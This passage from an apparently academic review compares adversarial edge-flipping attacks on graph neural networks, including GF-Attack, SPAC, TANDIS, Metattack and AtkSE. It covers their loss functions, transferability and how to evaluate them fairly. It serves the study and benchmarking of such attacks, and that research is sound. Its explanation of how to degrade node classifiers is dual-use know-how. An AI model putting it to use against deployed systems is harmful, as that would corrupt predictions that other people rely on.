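Despite this, GF-Attack beat the other label-free attacks in both papers' GCN tests. The attacker could flip one edge per target. The table shows the change in a GCN's accuracy in percentage points. RL-S2V, a 2018 attack by Dai and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to learn which edges to change.

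| Attack | Cora, 2019 | Citeseer, 2019 | Cora, 2021 evasion | Citeseer, 2021 evasion | Cora, 2021 poisoning | Citeseer, 2021 poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flip | −1.9 | −2.9 | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| DeepWalk attack | −3.6 | −3.5 | −2.8 | −1.9 | −3.9 | −5.4 |
| RL-S2V | −5.2 | −6.5 | −3.3 | −2.3 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| GF-Attack | −7.6 | −7.8 | −4.8 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −8.5 |

The 2019 paper describes an evasion attack on GCNs, but its figures for GF-Attack are well above the 2021 evasion results. RL-S2V also did less damage in the 2021 tests, so GF-Attack still outperformed it. Neither paper reports standard deviations.

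The attacker in the 2019 paper also had to know the victim's model type, because GCNs and random-walk methods had different losses. In 2021 Chang and colleagues used the GCN loss against every victim. They proved that, when the eigenvalues in the sum are negative, the loss for a given $K$ is a lower bound on the loss for any smaller $K$. An attacker who doesn't know the number of layers can therefore choose a fairly large $K$, and $K=5$ was the strongest choice in most of their tests.

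### Maximising the change in the eigenvalues

Lin, Blaser and Wang (2021), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, dropped the low-rank argument. Their attack, SPAC, maximises the distance between the sorted Laplacian eigenvalues of the clean and altered graphs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPAC}} = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\nu_k-\nu'_k)^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

A graph with four nodes and two edges, $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$, has eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding the edge $b$–$c$ turns it into a chain with eigenvalues 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, so the spectral distance is $\sqrt{0.25+0.25} \approx 0.71$.

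On a real graph the attacker needs a gradient, and eigenvalues have a simple one. Differentiate $Lu_k = \nu_k u_k$ and multiply by $u_k^{\top}$ from the left. The terms with the change in $u_k$ cancel, which leaves

$$d\nu_k = u_k^{\top}(dL)\,u_k, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\partial \nu_k}{\partial L} = u_k u_k^{\top}.$$

Changing an edge's weight alters $L$ both directly and through the degrees of its two ends. With $y = D^{-1/2}u_k$, the combined effect is

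$$\frac{\partial \nu_k}{\partial A_{ab}} = (y_a-y_b)^2 - \nu_k\left(y_a^2+y_b^2\right).$$

The second term is nearly zero for the smallest eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors are almost constant within a tightly linked cluster and differ between clusters, so the first term is largest for an edge that joins two clusters. Clusters tend to match classes on a homophilic graph, so an objective without labels can favour edges between classes.

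The formula for the gradient requires distinct eigenvalues, and the four-node graph has two repeated pairs. Lin and colleagues add a little random noise to the adjacency matrix to break such ties. The search also has to start from a slightly altered graph, because the distance from the clean graph is smallest at the clean graph itself, where the gradient is zero. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026), which studies models meant to work across many graphs, reports the same zero gradient for an objective based on representations. Its attack maximises the task loss instead and treats the change in representation as a consequence.

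SPAC runs PGD for 100 steps, and finding all the eigenvalues at each step takes time proportional to $n^3$. A faster version tracks only the 128 smallest and 64 largest eigenvalues. It calculates them exactly every ten steps and estimates their changes in between. On Cora, this cut the running time from 213 to 75 seconds.

On its own, SPAC uses only the graph. A white-box attacker can add it to a classification loss,

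$$\max_{A'}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPAC}},$$

where Lin and colleagues set $\beta$ to about 1,000 times the graph's density, from 0.8 on Citeseer to 15 on Polblogs. They tested both forms on a two-layer GCN with a 5% budget. Blogcatalog is a social network with 5,196 nodes and about 172,000 links. The figures are the percentages of test nodes that the GCN misclassified in the evasion tests, so a higher number means a stronger attack.

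| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Blogcatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 |
| Random flips | 18.9 | 30.1 | 15.3 | 28.0 |
| GF-Attack | 19.8 | 31.1 | 17.9 | 33.3 |
| DICE (uses true classes) | 20.5 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 32.9 |
| SPAC | 22.0 | 31.4 | 21.2 | 35.4 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 23.7 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 44.1 |
| The same plus SPAC | 25.5 | 35.2 | 18.8 | 45.8 |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner | 24.9 | 38.8 | 21.6 | 44.7 |
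| The same plus SPAC | 26.0 | 39.5 | 22.9 | 46.4 |

SPAC did more damage than DICE on all four graphs without using labels, but the classification losses were usually much stronger. On Citeseer, SPAC added 1.9 points of error, compared with 9.3 for the Carlini-Wagner loss. On Polblogs, however, SPAC alone did more damage than cross-entropy alone or the two combined.

In poisoning tests, the GCN trained on the altered graph and then classified nodes on the clean one. This isolates the damage to the weights and probably explains why Meta-Self produced a 42.7% error rate on Cora, far higher than in the tests that used the altered graph throughout. SPAC alone produced a 22.2% error rate on Cora. Adding SPAC to Meta-Self raised the rate to 48.9% on Cora but lowered it from 47.8% to 47.2% on Polblogs.

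Across the five classification-based attacks and four graphs, adding the spectral term helped in 18 of 20 comparisons, typically by one or two points. Without standard deviations, a single gain of that size means little, but 18 out of 20 is hard to attribute to chance. The term therefore seems more useful as a supplement to a classification loss than as a replacement for one.

### TANDIS: distorting a node's neighbourhood

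Eigenvalues describe the whole graph, whereas a local attacker cares about one node. Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, start from the idea that most GNNs give similar embeddings to nodes with similar neighbourhoods. Changing a node's neighbourhood should therefore move its embedding, whatever the model or task. If $\mathcal{N}(t)$ is the set of nodes within $k$ steps of the target $t$, and $\mathcal{N}'(t)$ is the same set after the attack, the distortion is

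$$\delta(t) = 1-\frac{|\mathcal{N}(t)\cap\mathcal{N}'(t)|}{|\mathcal{N}(t)\cup\mathcal{N}'(t)|}.$$

In the four-node graph, adding $b$–$c$ expands the two-step neighbourhood of $b$ from $\{a\}$ to $\{a,c,d\}$, a distortion of two thirds.

Finding the flips that maximise this quantity is NP-hard even for $k=2$, so their attack, TANDIS, learns an approximation:

1. Train a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that is especially good at telling different neighbourhoods apart, on random walks without class labels, much as DeepWalk learns its embeddings.
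2. After a flip, measure the target's average distance in embedding space to its original neighbours, and subtract its average distance to its new ones. The result is zero if the neighbourhood hasn't changed, and large if the target has moved away from its old neighbours towards the new ones.
3. Train a second network by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to predict how much distortion each flip will eventually produce, including the effect of later flips.
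4. To attack a node, make the flip with the highest prediction, update the graph and repeat until the budget runs out.

The attacker needs the graph and features, but not the labels or the victim's architecture. Training takes up to three hours per graph, but attacks on PubMed then run more than 1,000 times faster than GF-Attack. Greedy search on the same objective was about 20% more effective in a small test, but took over 10,000 times as long.

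Sharma and colleagues ran evasion attacks on five kinds of model, with budgets of 1 to 20 flips per target. They report drops in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, and the table gives the remaining accuracy calculated from those drops. P-GNN is a model that uses each node's position in the graph.

| Victim and graph | Clean | GF-Attack, 1 flip | TANDIS, 1 flip | GF-Attack, 5 flips | TANDIS, 5 flips | GF-Attack, 20 flips | TANDIS, 20 flips |
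|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 81.6% | 77.5% | 65.9% | 63.2% | 46.9% | 37.9% | 34.2% |
| GraphSAGE, Cora | 80.8% | 78.5% | 78.7% | 67.2% | 69.1% | 50.1% | 48.1% |
| P-GNN, Cora | 78.3% | 75.7% | 74.5% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 42.4% | 14.8% |
| GCN, Citeseer | 73.9% | 70.3% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 40.7% | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| GNNGuard, Citeseer | 75.2% | 72.0% | 69.6% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 45.7% | 47.3% |

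Across five models, four budgets and two graphs, TANDIS was stronger than GF-Attack in 27 of 40 comparisons and weaker in 11, with two ties. On Cora, 20 flips is several times the number of links an average node has, so the one-flip results are a better test of the choice of objective. With one flip, TANDIS's gains over GF-Attack are large against GCNs but small or absent against GraphSAGE.

These tests also independently check GF-Attack. One flip lowered a GCN's score by 4.1 points on Cora and 3.6 on Citeseer, close to the 2021 evasion figures and about half the 2019 ones.

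Not choosing a model can also weaken the attack. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the GIN's embeddings with those of a GCN, the attack became stronger against GNNs that average over neighbours but weaker against P-GNN.

### A large change may cross no boundary

Neither spectral distance nor neighbourhood distortion depends on the classes. In the four-node graph, the edge $b$–$c$ has a spectral distance of 0.71 and distorts the neighbourhood of $b$ by two thirds, whatever the nodes' features and labels. The next table shows how the same edge affects predictions under three sets of features. The model, a two-layer GCN with no ReLU and weights of 1, predicts red for a positive score and blue for a negative one.

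| Features of $a, b, c, d$ | True classes | Errors before | Scores after adding $b$–$c$ | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | red, red, blue, blue | 0 | 0.62, 0.37, −0.37, −0.62 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, −1, −1 | red, red, blue, blue | 0 | 0.02, −0.21, −0.66, −0.73 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1.5 | all red | 2 | 0.89, 0.75, 0.24, −0.15 | 1 |

In the first case, every score shrinks but no prediction changes. In the second, $b$ becomes misclassified. In the third, the flip corrects an error because it connects $c$ to a reliable neighbour.

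An attack can also cause misclassifications without changing the eigenvalues. Suppose the features are 1, 1, −2 and −2, and the attacker replaces both links with $a$–$c$ and $b$–$d$. The graph still consists of two separate pairs, so its eigenvalues stay the same and the spectral distance is zero, but its eigenvectors change. Every node now scores −0.5, and the model misclassifies both red nodes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't control the eigenvectors and name this as a direction for further work.

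Measuring the change in the embeddings or logits directly would catch this case, but even an arbitrarily large change wouldn't guarantee an error, since adding the same number to all of a node's logits leaves their order intact. If a node's logits change by a vector $\delta$, its margin can fall by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\delta\|$, so a node with a larger margin than that keeps its class.

The perturbation that changes the output most can even reinforce correct predictions. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) writes each feature perturbation as a sum of eigenvectors of $\hat{A}^{2L}$, where $L$ here is the number of layers. Among perturbations of the same total size, one along the leading eigenvector changes the output most. On a connected graph, all entries of that eigenvector have the same sign, so the perturbation pushes every node's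 logits in the same direction. This harms nodes of some classes but makes nodes of the favoured class harder to misclassify.

*PEANUT* (2026) presents an attack that maximises the change in node representations, and acknowledges that this objection applies to it. The attack does not control the direction of the change, and the predicted classes stay the same if the ranking of the scores does. In practice, the changes were large enough to cause significant misclassification. The attack did more harm in graph regression, where the model predicts a number for the whole graph. This is consistent with the objection, because small changes don't have to cross a decision boundary to affect a regression output.

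The earlier papers support a similar answer and provide some evidence of how these attacks work. On an artificial graph with clear clusters, SPAC added edges between clusters and removed edges within them. On Cora, with a 40% budget, adding the spectral term to cross-entropy led to more new edges between classes. Sharma and colleagues found that distortion tended to be greater for edges to nodes with dissimilar features, though the correlation was only −0.20. In each case, the attack damages classification because large structural changes often happen to mix classes. Whether they do depends on how well the graph's clusters match its labels.

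TANDIS also gives the clearest evidence that the size of the change doesn't determine the harm. On PubMed, with one flip per target, a GCN lost 41.6% of its accuracy in node classification, 3.5% in link prediction and 0.8% in pairwise classification, where the model predicts whether two nodes share a class. TANDIS chooses its flips from the target's neighbourhood alone, whatever the task, so the objective can't explain this difference. Sharma and colleagues conclude that node classification is easier to attack, but GF-Attack did slightly better than TANDIS at link prediction in the same test, causing a 5.6% drop.

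Someone who wants to disrupt several tasks can also include them all in the loss. *MUGEN* (2026) does this to protect a dataset, altering its features so that others can't train useful models on it. It uses one shared GNN with separate output layers for node classification, graph classification and link prediction. This requires labels and a list of likely tasks, but the loss then measures predictions as well as the separation between classes.

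## How can two surrogate losses be compared fairly?

Most published comparisons are between whole attacks. TANDIS and GF-Attack, for example, differ in their objectives, their models and how they choose flips, so any of these could explain a gap in accuracy. Isolating the effect of the loss requires changing only the loss, as Geisler and colleagues largely did for white-box evasion.

### Changing one loss and nothing else

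For a poisoning attack, a controlled comparison could run as follows:

1. Draw a data split and tune the victim on the clean graph, using only the training and validation nodes.
2. Train a surrogate model on the clean graph and save its pseudo-labels, so that both losses aim at the same classes.
3. Run the same search with each loss, using the same surrogate architecture, random seeds, budget and stealth rules.
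4. Train several victims on each altered graph, with the same seeds for both losses.
5. Subtract one accuracy from the other within the split, then repeat everything on new splits.

In a PGD attack, each loss needs its own step size, chosen from the same number of trials, because multiplying a loss by ten has the same effect as making the step size ten times larger. For example, at the decision boundary between two classes, the tanh margin gives a node a weight of 1 and GraD's loss gives it 0.25, so with a shared step size GraD's loss would move the edge probabilities a quarter as fast. Multiplying the loss by ten doesn't affect a greedy attack, because the ranking of the edges stays the same.

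The experimenter should also choose these settings without looking at the final victim's test accuracy. A real attacker can't see it, and the loss with the most settings to try would have the most chances to do well by luck. Tuning on a separate model trained only for that purpose avoids both problems.

Attackers in the same comparison should have the same information, but an attack with the same name can use different information in different tests. DICE used every true label in the 2019 Metattack tests. In the SRLIM tests, Liu and colleagues gave it predicted classes for the unlabelled nodes, which weakens DICE but makes it fairer to compare with a gray-box method. They also kept the victim's architecture, training time and optimiser the same for every attack, though this doesn't control for how much effort went into tuning each attack.

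### Two losses, four combinations

A poisoning attacker chooses both an attack loss and a surrogate training loss. If a new method changes both and lowers accuracy by two more points, we can't tell which change was responsible. Testing all four combinations of old and new losses would show this. Yoon and colleagues report results on Polblogs for three of the four, measured as a GCN's accuracy after an attack on 5% of the edges.

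| Surrogate training loss | Attack loss: cross-entropy | Attack loss: GraD's |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.6% (Metattack) | 75.1% (GraD) |
| Cross-entropy plus contrastive term | 75.1% (Metacon-S) | not reported |

Each change alone lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. If the two effects added up, the missing combination would leave accuracy at 73.6%. The combination could lower accuracy by less if both changes lead the attacker to the same edges. The two could also interfere, because the contrastive term changes how confident the surrogate is, and GraD's loss uses that confidence to weight nodes. Yoon and colleagues point out that their training loss would work with any of these attacks, so the missing test should be easy to run.

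This grid isn't perfectly controlled, because Metacon was tuned but GraD was run with its published settings. Changing the training loss can also change the pseudo-labels, and so change which nodes the attack loss treats as correctly classified. The procedure above therefore uses the same saved set of pseudo-labels for every combination.

### What each measurement can show

Ranking by accuracy at a single budget can give the wrong order. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, one flip per target caused 34.0% errors on heterophilic graphs and 27.8% on homophilic ones, averaged over attacks and undefended victims. Five flips reversed the order, causing 46.9% errors on heterophilic graphs and 52.2% on homophilic ones. Measuring several budgets takes little extra computation with a greedy attack, because a run to the largest budget passes through all the smaller ones. PGD needs a separate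 run for each budget, since the budget affects every update.

Plotting the attack loss against accuracy, for the surrogate as well as the victim, helps to locate a failure:

| Attack loss on the surrogate | Surrogate's accuracy | Victim's accuracy | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not rise | holds | holds | the search, or a sign error in the code |
| rises | holds | holds | the loss rewards something other than errors |
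| rises | falls | holds | the attack doesn't transfer |

Ma and colleagues call the pattern in the second row a discrepancy between the loss and the misclassification rate. Each loss has its own scale, so the heights of two loss curves aren't comparable, and only accuracy provides a common scale.

A drop in accuracy shows only the net change in errors. Suppose one loss causes 100 new errors and corrects 20 old ones, while another causes 80 and corrects none. Both attacks lower accuracy equally, but the first also corrects errors, a flaw that might be worth fixing. Comparing every node's margin before and after the attack would reveal this flaw, and would also show whether the attack used edge flips on nodes that were already misclassified. In a poisoning test, some predictions change merely because the victim model is retrained. Training two victims on the clean graph with different seeds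 shows how many such changes to expect.

Counting the types of edges an attack flips helps explain its result but doesn't show which attack is better. The counts should at least separate insertions from deletions, and edges within a class from edges between classes. For poisoning, they should also record how many endpoints of each flipped edge are labelled. These counts mean little unless they are compared with the counts that random flips would give.

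### Ten runs on one altered graph

An accuracy after poisoning depends on three random draws. The data split determines which nodes have labels. The attack seed sets the surrogate's initial weights, which affect the choice of edges. The victim seed sets the initial weights of the model that trains on the result. If these draws contribute independent variances $\sigma_S^2$, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_V^2$, the variance of the mean accuracy is

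$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{n_S} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_S n_A} + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{n_S n_A n_V},$$

for $n_S$ splits, $n_A$ attacks per split and $n_V$ victims per altered graph.

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 point across splits, 1 across attacks and 0.5 across victims. An experimenter who alters one graph and trains ten victims on it will see a spread of about 0.5 points and calculate a standard error of 0.16. The real standard error is 1.42, nine times as large, because all ten victims share one split and one set of flips. Training more victims doesn't reduce the error from the split or the flips. Five runs that each use a new split, a new attack and a new victim have a standard error of 0.67 and need half as many victims.

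Attack seeds matter because each step of a greedy attack depends on the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues found that the surrogate's initial weights can reverse the ranking of two edges. A different first flip changes the graph on which the attacker computes the next gradient, so two runs of the same attack may choose quite different edges.

Subtracting accuracies within a split, as in step 5, cancels the effect of that split being easy or hard for both losses. A split can still suit one loss better than the other, so the comparison needs several splits.

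Researchers often don't report which of the three draws they repeated. Yoon and colleagues report accuracies over five runs, but their average flip counts on Citeseer include 4.5 and 177.5. Five whole numbers can't have an average ending in .5, so those counts must come from an even number of altered graphs, perhaps two. The accuracies may come from more graphs, but it isn't certain that every run included a new attack. Liu and colleagues repeated each AtkSE experiment ten times, but their description also doesn't make clear whether each repetition included a new attack.

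### Why did EpoAtk and AtkSE do so badly on Cora?

In a 2024 rerun by Yoon and colleagues, AtkSE and EpoAtk did less damage than Metattack, the attack they were supposed to improve on. With a 5% budget on Cora, a GCN had 76.9% accuracy after Metattack, 79.5% after AtkSE and 82.9% after EpoAtk, compared with 82.7% after random flips. Lin, Zhou and colleagues designed EpoAtk, described in *Exploratory adversarial attacks on graph neural networks*, because gradient-based attacks often give poor results on discrete graphs. Its exploration step evaluates candidate edges by the loss they produce. AtkSE is designed to make the gradients themselves more reliable. Neither is mainly a change of loss, but the same kind of discrepancy could affect any comparison between losses.

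The AtkSE paper by Liu and colleagues tested all three attacks in 2022 on the same four datasets with the same budget. The next table gives the drop in a GCN's accuracy in percentage points, with the 2022 result first and the 2024 result second.

| Attack | Cora | Cora ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0.5 / 0.9 | 1.2 / 1.3 | 2.1 / 0.6 | 11.4 / 3.4 |
| Metattack (Meta-Self) | 5.9 / 6.7 | 7.8 / 8.9 | 9.5 / 8.0 | 19.6 / 18.4 |
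| EpoAtk | 4.7 / 0.7 | 2.7 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 0.9 | 12.8 / 0.6 |
| AtkSE | 8.0 / 4.1 | 10.0 / 4.7 | 10.4 / 1.9 | 23.9 / 16.3 |

Metattack's drops differ by at most 1.5 points between the two tests on every graph, while AtkSE's differ by 3.9 to 8.5. A difference in data or victim models seems unlikely to fully explain this, because it would have to weaken AtkSE but leave Metattack almost unchanged. The evidence against this explanation is strongest on Cora ML, where random flips also did the same damage in both tests. It is weaker on Polblogs, where random flips did over three times as much damage in the 2022 test, so the two tests must have differed in some more general way.

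The known differences in setup are small. Both papers labelled 10% of the nodes for training, but Yoon and colleagues set aside another 10% for validation, while Liu and colleagues describe only labelled and unlabelled nodes. Yoon and colleagues also used only the largest connected component of each graph. Both used a linear surrogate to attack an ordinary GCN.

Tuning is a more plausible cause of the disagreement over AtkSE. Liu and colleagues chose its noise level for each dataset by grid search and describe no similar search for the rival attacks. Yoon and colleagues tuned their own method but ran AtkSE with its published settings, so each group's comparison favoured its own attack. But the noise level alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The AtkSE paper gives the value used for Citeseer, where the two results differ most, and removing the noise there weakened the attack by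 only 0.5 points in the 2022 tests.

Chance could explain part of the gap on Cora. AtkSE's standard deviation there was 2.3 points in 2024, compared with 0.4 in 2022, so one or two unusually weak attacks may have pulled down the average. On Cora ML, though, the gap is several times the standard error of either result.

EpoAtk was already weaker than Metattack on all four graphs in the AtkSE paper, before the rerun, although the SRLIM paper, from the same group, had found EpoAtk stronger on Cora. Liu and colleagues mention that EpoAtk was originally a white-box attack, which they adapted to the gray-box setting. Different papers may therefore have tested different adaptations under the same name, or kept settings that suited an attacker with more information.

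The flip counts rule out some simpler explanations for EpoAtk's weak result on Citeseer. EpoAtk made 31.5 flips between labelled nodes and 151 between labelled and unlabelled nodes. It therefore spent nearly its whole budget in the part of the graph where Metattack does its damage, yet accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Yoon and colleagues didn't report whether the new edges joined nodes of the same class, which would be the most useful thing to know. If many did, the code might be following the gradient in the wrong direction.

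Sign errors are easy to make in this kind of attack. The AtkSE paper defines its attack loss as negative cross-entropy, but its rule for choosing edges favours those that increase this loss. Taken literally, the attack would make the surrogate more accurate. The paper's results show that its code can't have worked that way, and Yoon and colleagues used the published code. But someone who reimplemented the attack from the formulas could still get an ineffective attack.

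A simple test could narrow down the remaining explanations. With no momentum, no noise and a shortlist of one edge, AtkSE flips the edge with the largest meta-gradient, so it should perform like Metattack. So should EpoAtk with its exploration turned off. If the stripped-down versions fail to match Metattack, the fault is in the code or in settings unrelated to the new ideas. If they match, the experimenter can restore the parts one at a time and see which one makes the attack ineffective. Liu and colleagues removed each of AtkSE's three components separately, which raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 73.7% to between 74.5% and 75.2%, but they didn't report a version with all three removed.

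### The 2026 benchmark

The May 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues addresses many of these problems for local attacks. It tests six published attacks and a naive baseline, each in both evasion and poisoning settings. The main experiments use five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and three runs per split. Each run trains a new victim model and attacks 50 nodes that the model classifies correctly: the ten with the highest degrees, the ten with the lowest degrees, the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest margins, and ten chosen at random.

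Ngo and colleagues used 354,501 of their 453,461 training runs for tuning. For every split, they chose the victim's settings by validation accuracy on the clean graph, from 2,187 combinations for a GCN. They also tuned the surrogates, but a surrogate GCN had only 243 combinations. Five of the six attacks used a GCN as the surrogate. The sixth, SGA, which searches a small subgraph around the target, used a simplified linear version. Each attack used the same type of surrogate for every victim.

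The baseline, L¹D-RND, uses neither a surrogate nor a loss, so an attack that can't beat it has not benefited from its loss. It chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to add or delete an edge at the target. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest feature values.

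The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after a single flip. GOttack, a faster method related to Nettack, considers only nodes in certain structural positions.

| Attack | Cora, evasion | Cora, poisoning | Chameleon, evasion | Chameleon, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 35.6 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
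| PGD | 29.3 | 31.7 | 44.0 | 53.5 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 64.8 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 45.5 | 51.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 23.5 | 27.1 |

With larger budgets of two to five flips, Nettack came first in 36 of 48 evasion comparisons on homophilic graphs. The baseline came last on these graphs, with an average rank of 6.27, but on heterophilic graphs its average rank was 2.33, better than most of the published attacks. On a citation network with 169,343 nodes, only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit. SGA was the strongest at every budget, but Ngo and colleagues used only one split for this graph.

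Some of these ranks rest on very small differences. Fifteen runs with 50 targets make 750 attacks, so in the poisoning test on Cora, Nettack's lead over GOttack amounts to 251 successes against 250. The standard deviations printed for the GCN results on Cora, between 0.04 and 0.07, are probably fractions, which would make them 4 to 7 percentage points. If they were already in percentage points, such small gaps would look meaningful, but that is impossible. With 50 targets, the error rate of a run moves in steps of 2 points, so runs that average 32.13% must have a standard deviation of at least 0.5 points. If the values are fractions, PR-BCD's lead of 2.5 points over Nettack in the evasion test is only about 1.5 standard errors, even if all 15 runs are independent, and they probably aren't, because each split supplies three of them.

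The gaps on Chameleon are much larger, and some results also vary much more between runs. L¹D-RND had a standard deviation of 29 points in the evasion test, so hardly any run was close to its average of 21.9%.

The benchmark's most useful finding for comparing losses may be that attack success depends heavily on the victim's settings. Using tuned instead of fixed settings changed an attack's success rate by between −16.4 and +19.1 points, with an average absolute change of 5.2 points. Many of the published gains from a new loss are only one or two points. Success rates also depend on the mix of targets. Including nodes chosen by degree lowered them by 9.8 points on average and by 15 on PubMed, so the overall rate shouldn't be read as the share of all nodes that an attacker could get misclassified.

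However, the benchmark compares whole attacks and doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. It also leaves out Metattack, EpoAtk and AtkSE, so it can't settle the disagreement over those attacks. The same framework could be used to compare losses by running PR-BCD with cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss and the tanh margin, and reusing the tuned victim and surrogate models. Evaluating seven attacks took 98,960 training runs, so each additional loss would need roughly 14,000.

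## When does a surrogate loss transfer poorly?

An attack can raise its own loss and leave the victim's accuracy almost unchanged. Either the loss favours edges that don't cause misclassifications, or the edges cause misclassifications in the surrogate model but fewer in the victim. A tester who owns the victim model can find out which by attacking it directly with the same loss. If this lowers the victim's accuracy, the surrogate model was the problem; otherwise, the problem is the loss or the search.

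### Low homophily

A GCN can classify nodes well when most neighbours differ in class, as long as they differ consistently. Suppose every red node has a feature of 1 and three blue neighbours, and every blue node has a feature of −1 and three red neighbours. A model that averages each node's feature with those of its neighbours gets −0.5 for every red node. It therefore learns a negative weight, say −1, which gives red nodes a score of 0.5 and classifies them correctly.

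Linking a red node to a fourth blue node raises its score to 0.6, making the correct prediction more confident. The attacker has to add red neighbours instead, and the third one lowers the score to −0.14. A label-free loss that favours edges between different classes, because such edges do harm on most test graphs, would make the victim model more confident in the correct prediction here, and the fault would lie with the loss. Cross-entropy and the margin losses don't make this assumption, since they use the trained model to measure each edge's effect.

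Attacks with a classification loss can fail on heterophilic graphs. Ngo and colleagues tested single flips on one such graph, Squirrel, which has 5,201 nodes. One flip after training made a GCN misclassify 69.9% of targets under PR-BCD, 62.4% under FGA and 1.9% under Nettack. Nettack's linear surrogate probably doesn't explain its low rate, because SGA also uses a linear surrogate and reached 52.0%. The loss is also an unlikely cause, since its exact shape hardly matters for a single target. The remaining explanations are Nettack's stealth rules or some other part of its search. Rerunning Nettack without the rules would be a simple way to test this.

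Most of this evidence comes from victim models not designed for heterophily. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* adds three small heterophilic networks (Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell), in which fewer than 30% of links join nodes of the same class. But its attack changes features instead of edges, and its victim is still a two-layer GCN. It leaves models built for such graphs, namely H2GCN, GPR-GNN and LINKX, to future work.

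### A different architecture

Two equally accurate models can differ in how much an adversarial neighbour changes their predictions. A GCN combines a node's own features with its neighbours' features in one weighted sum, whereas GraphSAGE has separate weights for the two. For example, if a node and its only neighbour both have a feature of 1, and an attacker adds three neighbours with a feature of −1, plain averaging lowers the node's score from 1 to −0.2. If the model instead gives half the weight to the node itself and half to the neighbours' average, the score falls to 0.25, and no number of such neighbours can make it negative.

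A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour, so it may partly ignore a neighbour that looks out of place. A linear GCN does not learn these weights, so an attacker who uses one as the surrogate does not account for this behaviour.

Yoon and colleagues tested how well their poisoning attacks transferred to GraphSAGE and GAT, again using a linear GCN surrogate and a 5% budget. The table gives accuracy for GraphSAGE first, then GAT.

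| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 / 83.8 | 72.7 / 73.5 | 95.1 / 94.9 | 84.5 / 85.2 |
| CLGA | 80.7 / 81.3 | 71.8 / 72.6 | 92.6 / 90.0 | 82.6 / 82.5 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 82.7 / 83.8 | 73.3 / 74.1 | 85.6 / 83.5 | 85.1 / 85.5 |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner | 80.5 / 80.7 | 71.4 / 70.9 | 87.1 / 79.8 | 82.6 / 81.5 |
| Metattack | 78.2 / 78.7 | 69.4 / 69.1 | 86.6 / 80.9 | 80.9 / 79.8 |
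| GraD | 78.5 / 79.1 | 69.3 / 69.2 | 86.9 / 81.2 | 80.7 / 78.6 |
| Metacon-S | 77.3 / 77.0 | 66.4 / 68.0 | 86.8 / 81.5 | 80.4 / 78.8 |
| Metacon-D | 77.9 / 77.0 | 66.6 / 66.8 | 86.9 / 82.1 | 80.2 / 78.9 |

Metacon-D mostly remains a stronger attack than Metattack when the victim model changes. It is stronger in six of the eight comparisons, and both exceptions are on Polblogs. On Cora with a GAT as the victim, for example, accuracy is 77.0% under Metacon-D and 78.7% under Metattack.

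The next table shows how much damage carries over, measured as the drop in accuracy in percentage points, for a GCN, a GAT and GraphSAGE, in that order.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner | 3.0 / 3.1 / 1.1 | 3.0 / 2.6 / 1.3 | 16.8 / 15.1 / 8.0 | 3.6 / 3.7 / 1.9 |
| Metattack | 6.7 / 5.1 / 3.4 | 8.0 / 4.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 14.0 / 8.5 | 8.9 / 5.4 / 3.6 |
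| Metacon-D | 8.3 / 6.8 / 3.7 | 10.0 / 6.7 / 6.1 | 19.8 / 12.8 / 8.2 | 9.6 / 6.3 / 4.3 |

Every attack does roughly half as much damage to GraphSAGE, whatever the loss, which suggests that the cause is the surrogate model rather than the loss. Against a GAT, the PGD attack keeps 87% to 103% of its effect, while Metattack keeps only 55% to 76%. PGD relies on how an edge affects a trained model. Metattack also relies on how an edge changes the training of a linear GCN, and a GAT probably trains differently because it also has to learn attention weights. Metattack is still the stronger attack on the three graphs with features, because its effect is much larger to begin with. The PGD drops on those graphs are small enough for noise to matter, but the pattern holds on all four graphs.

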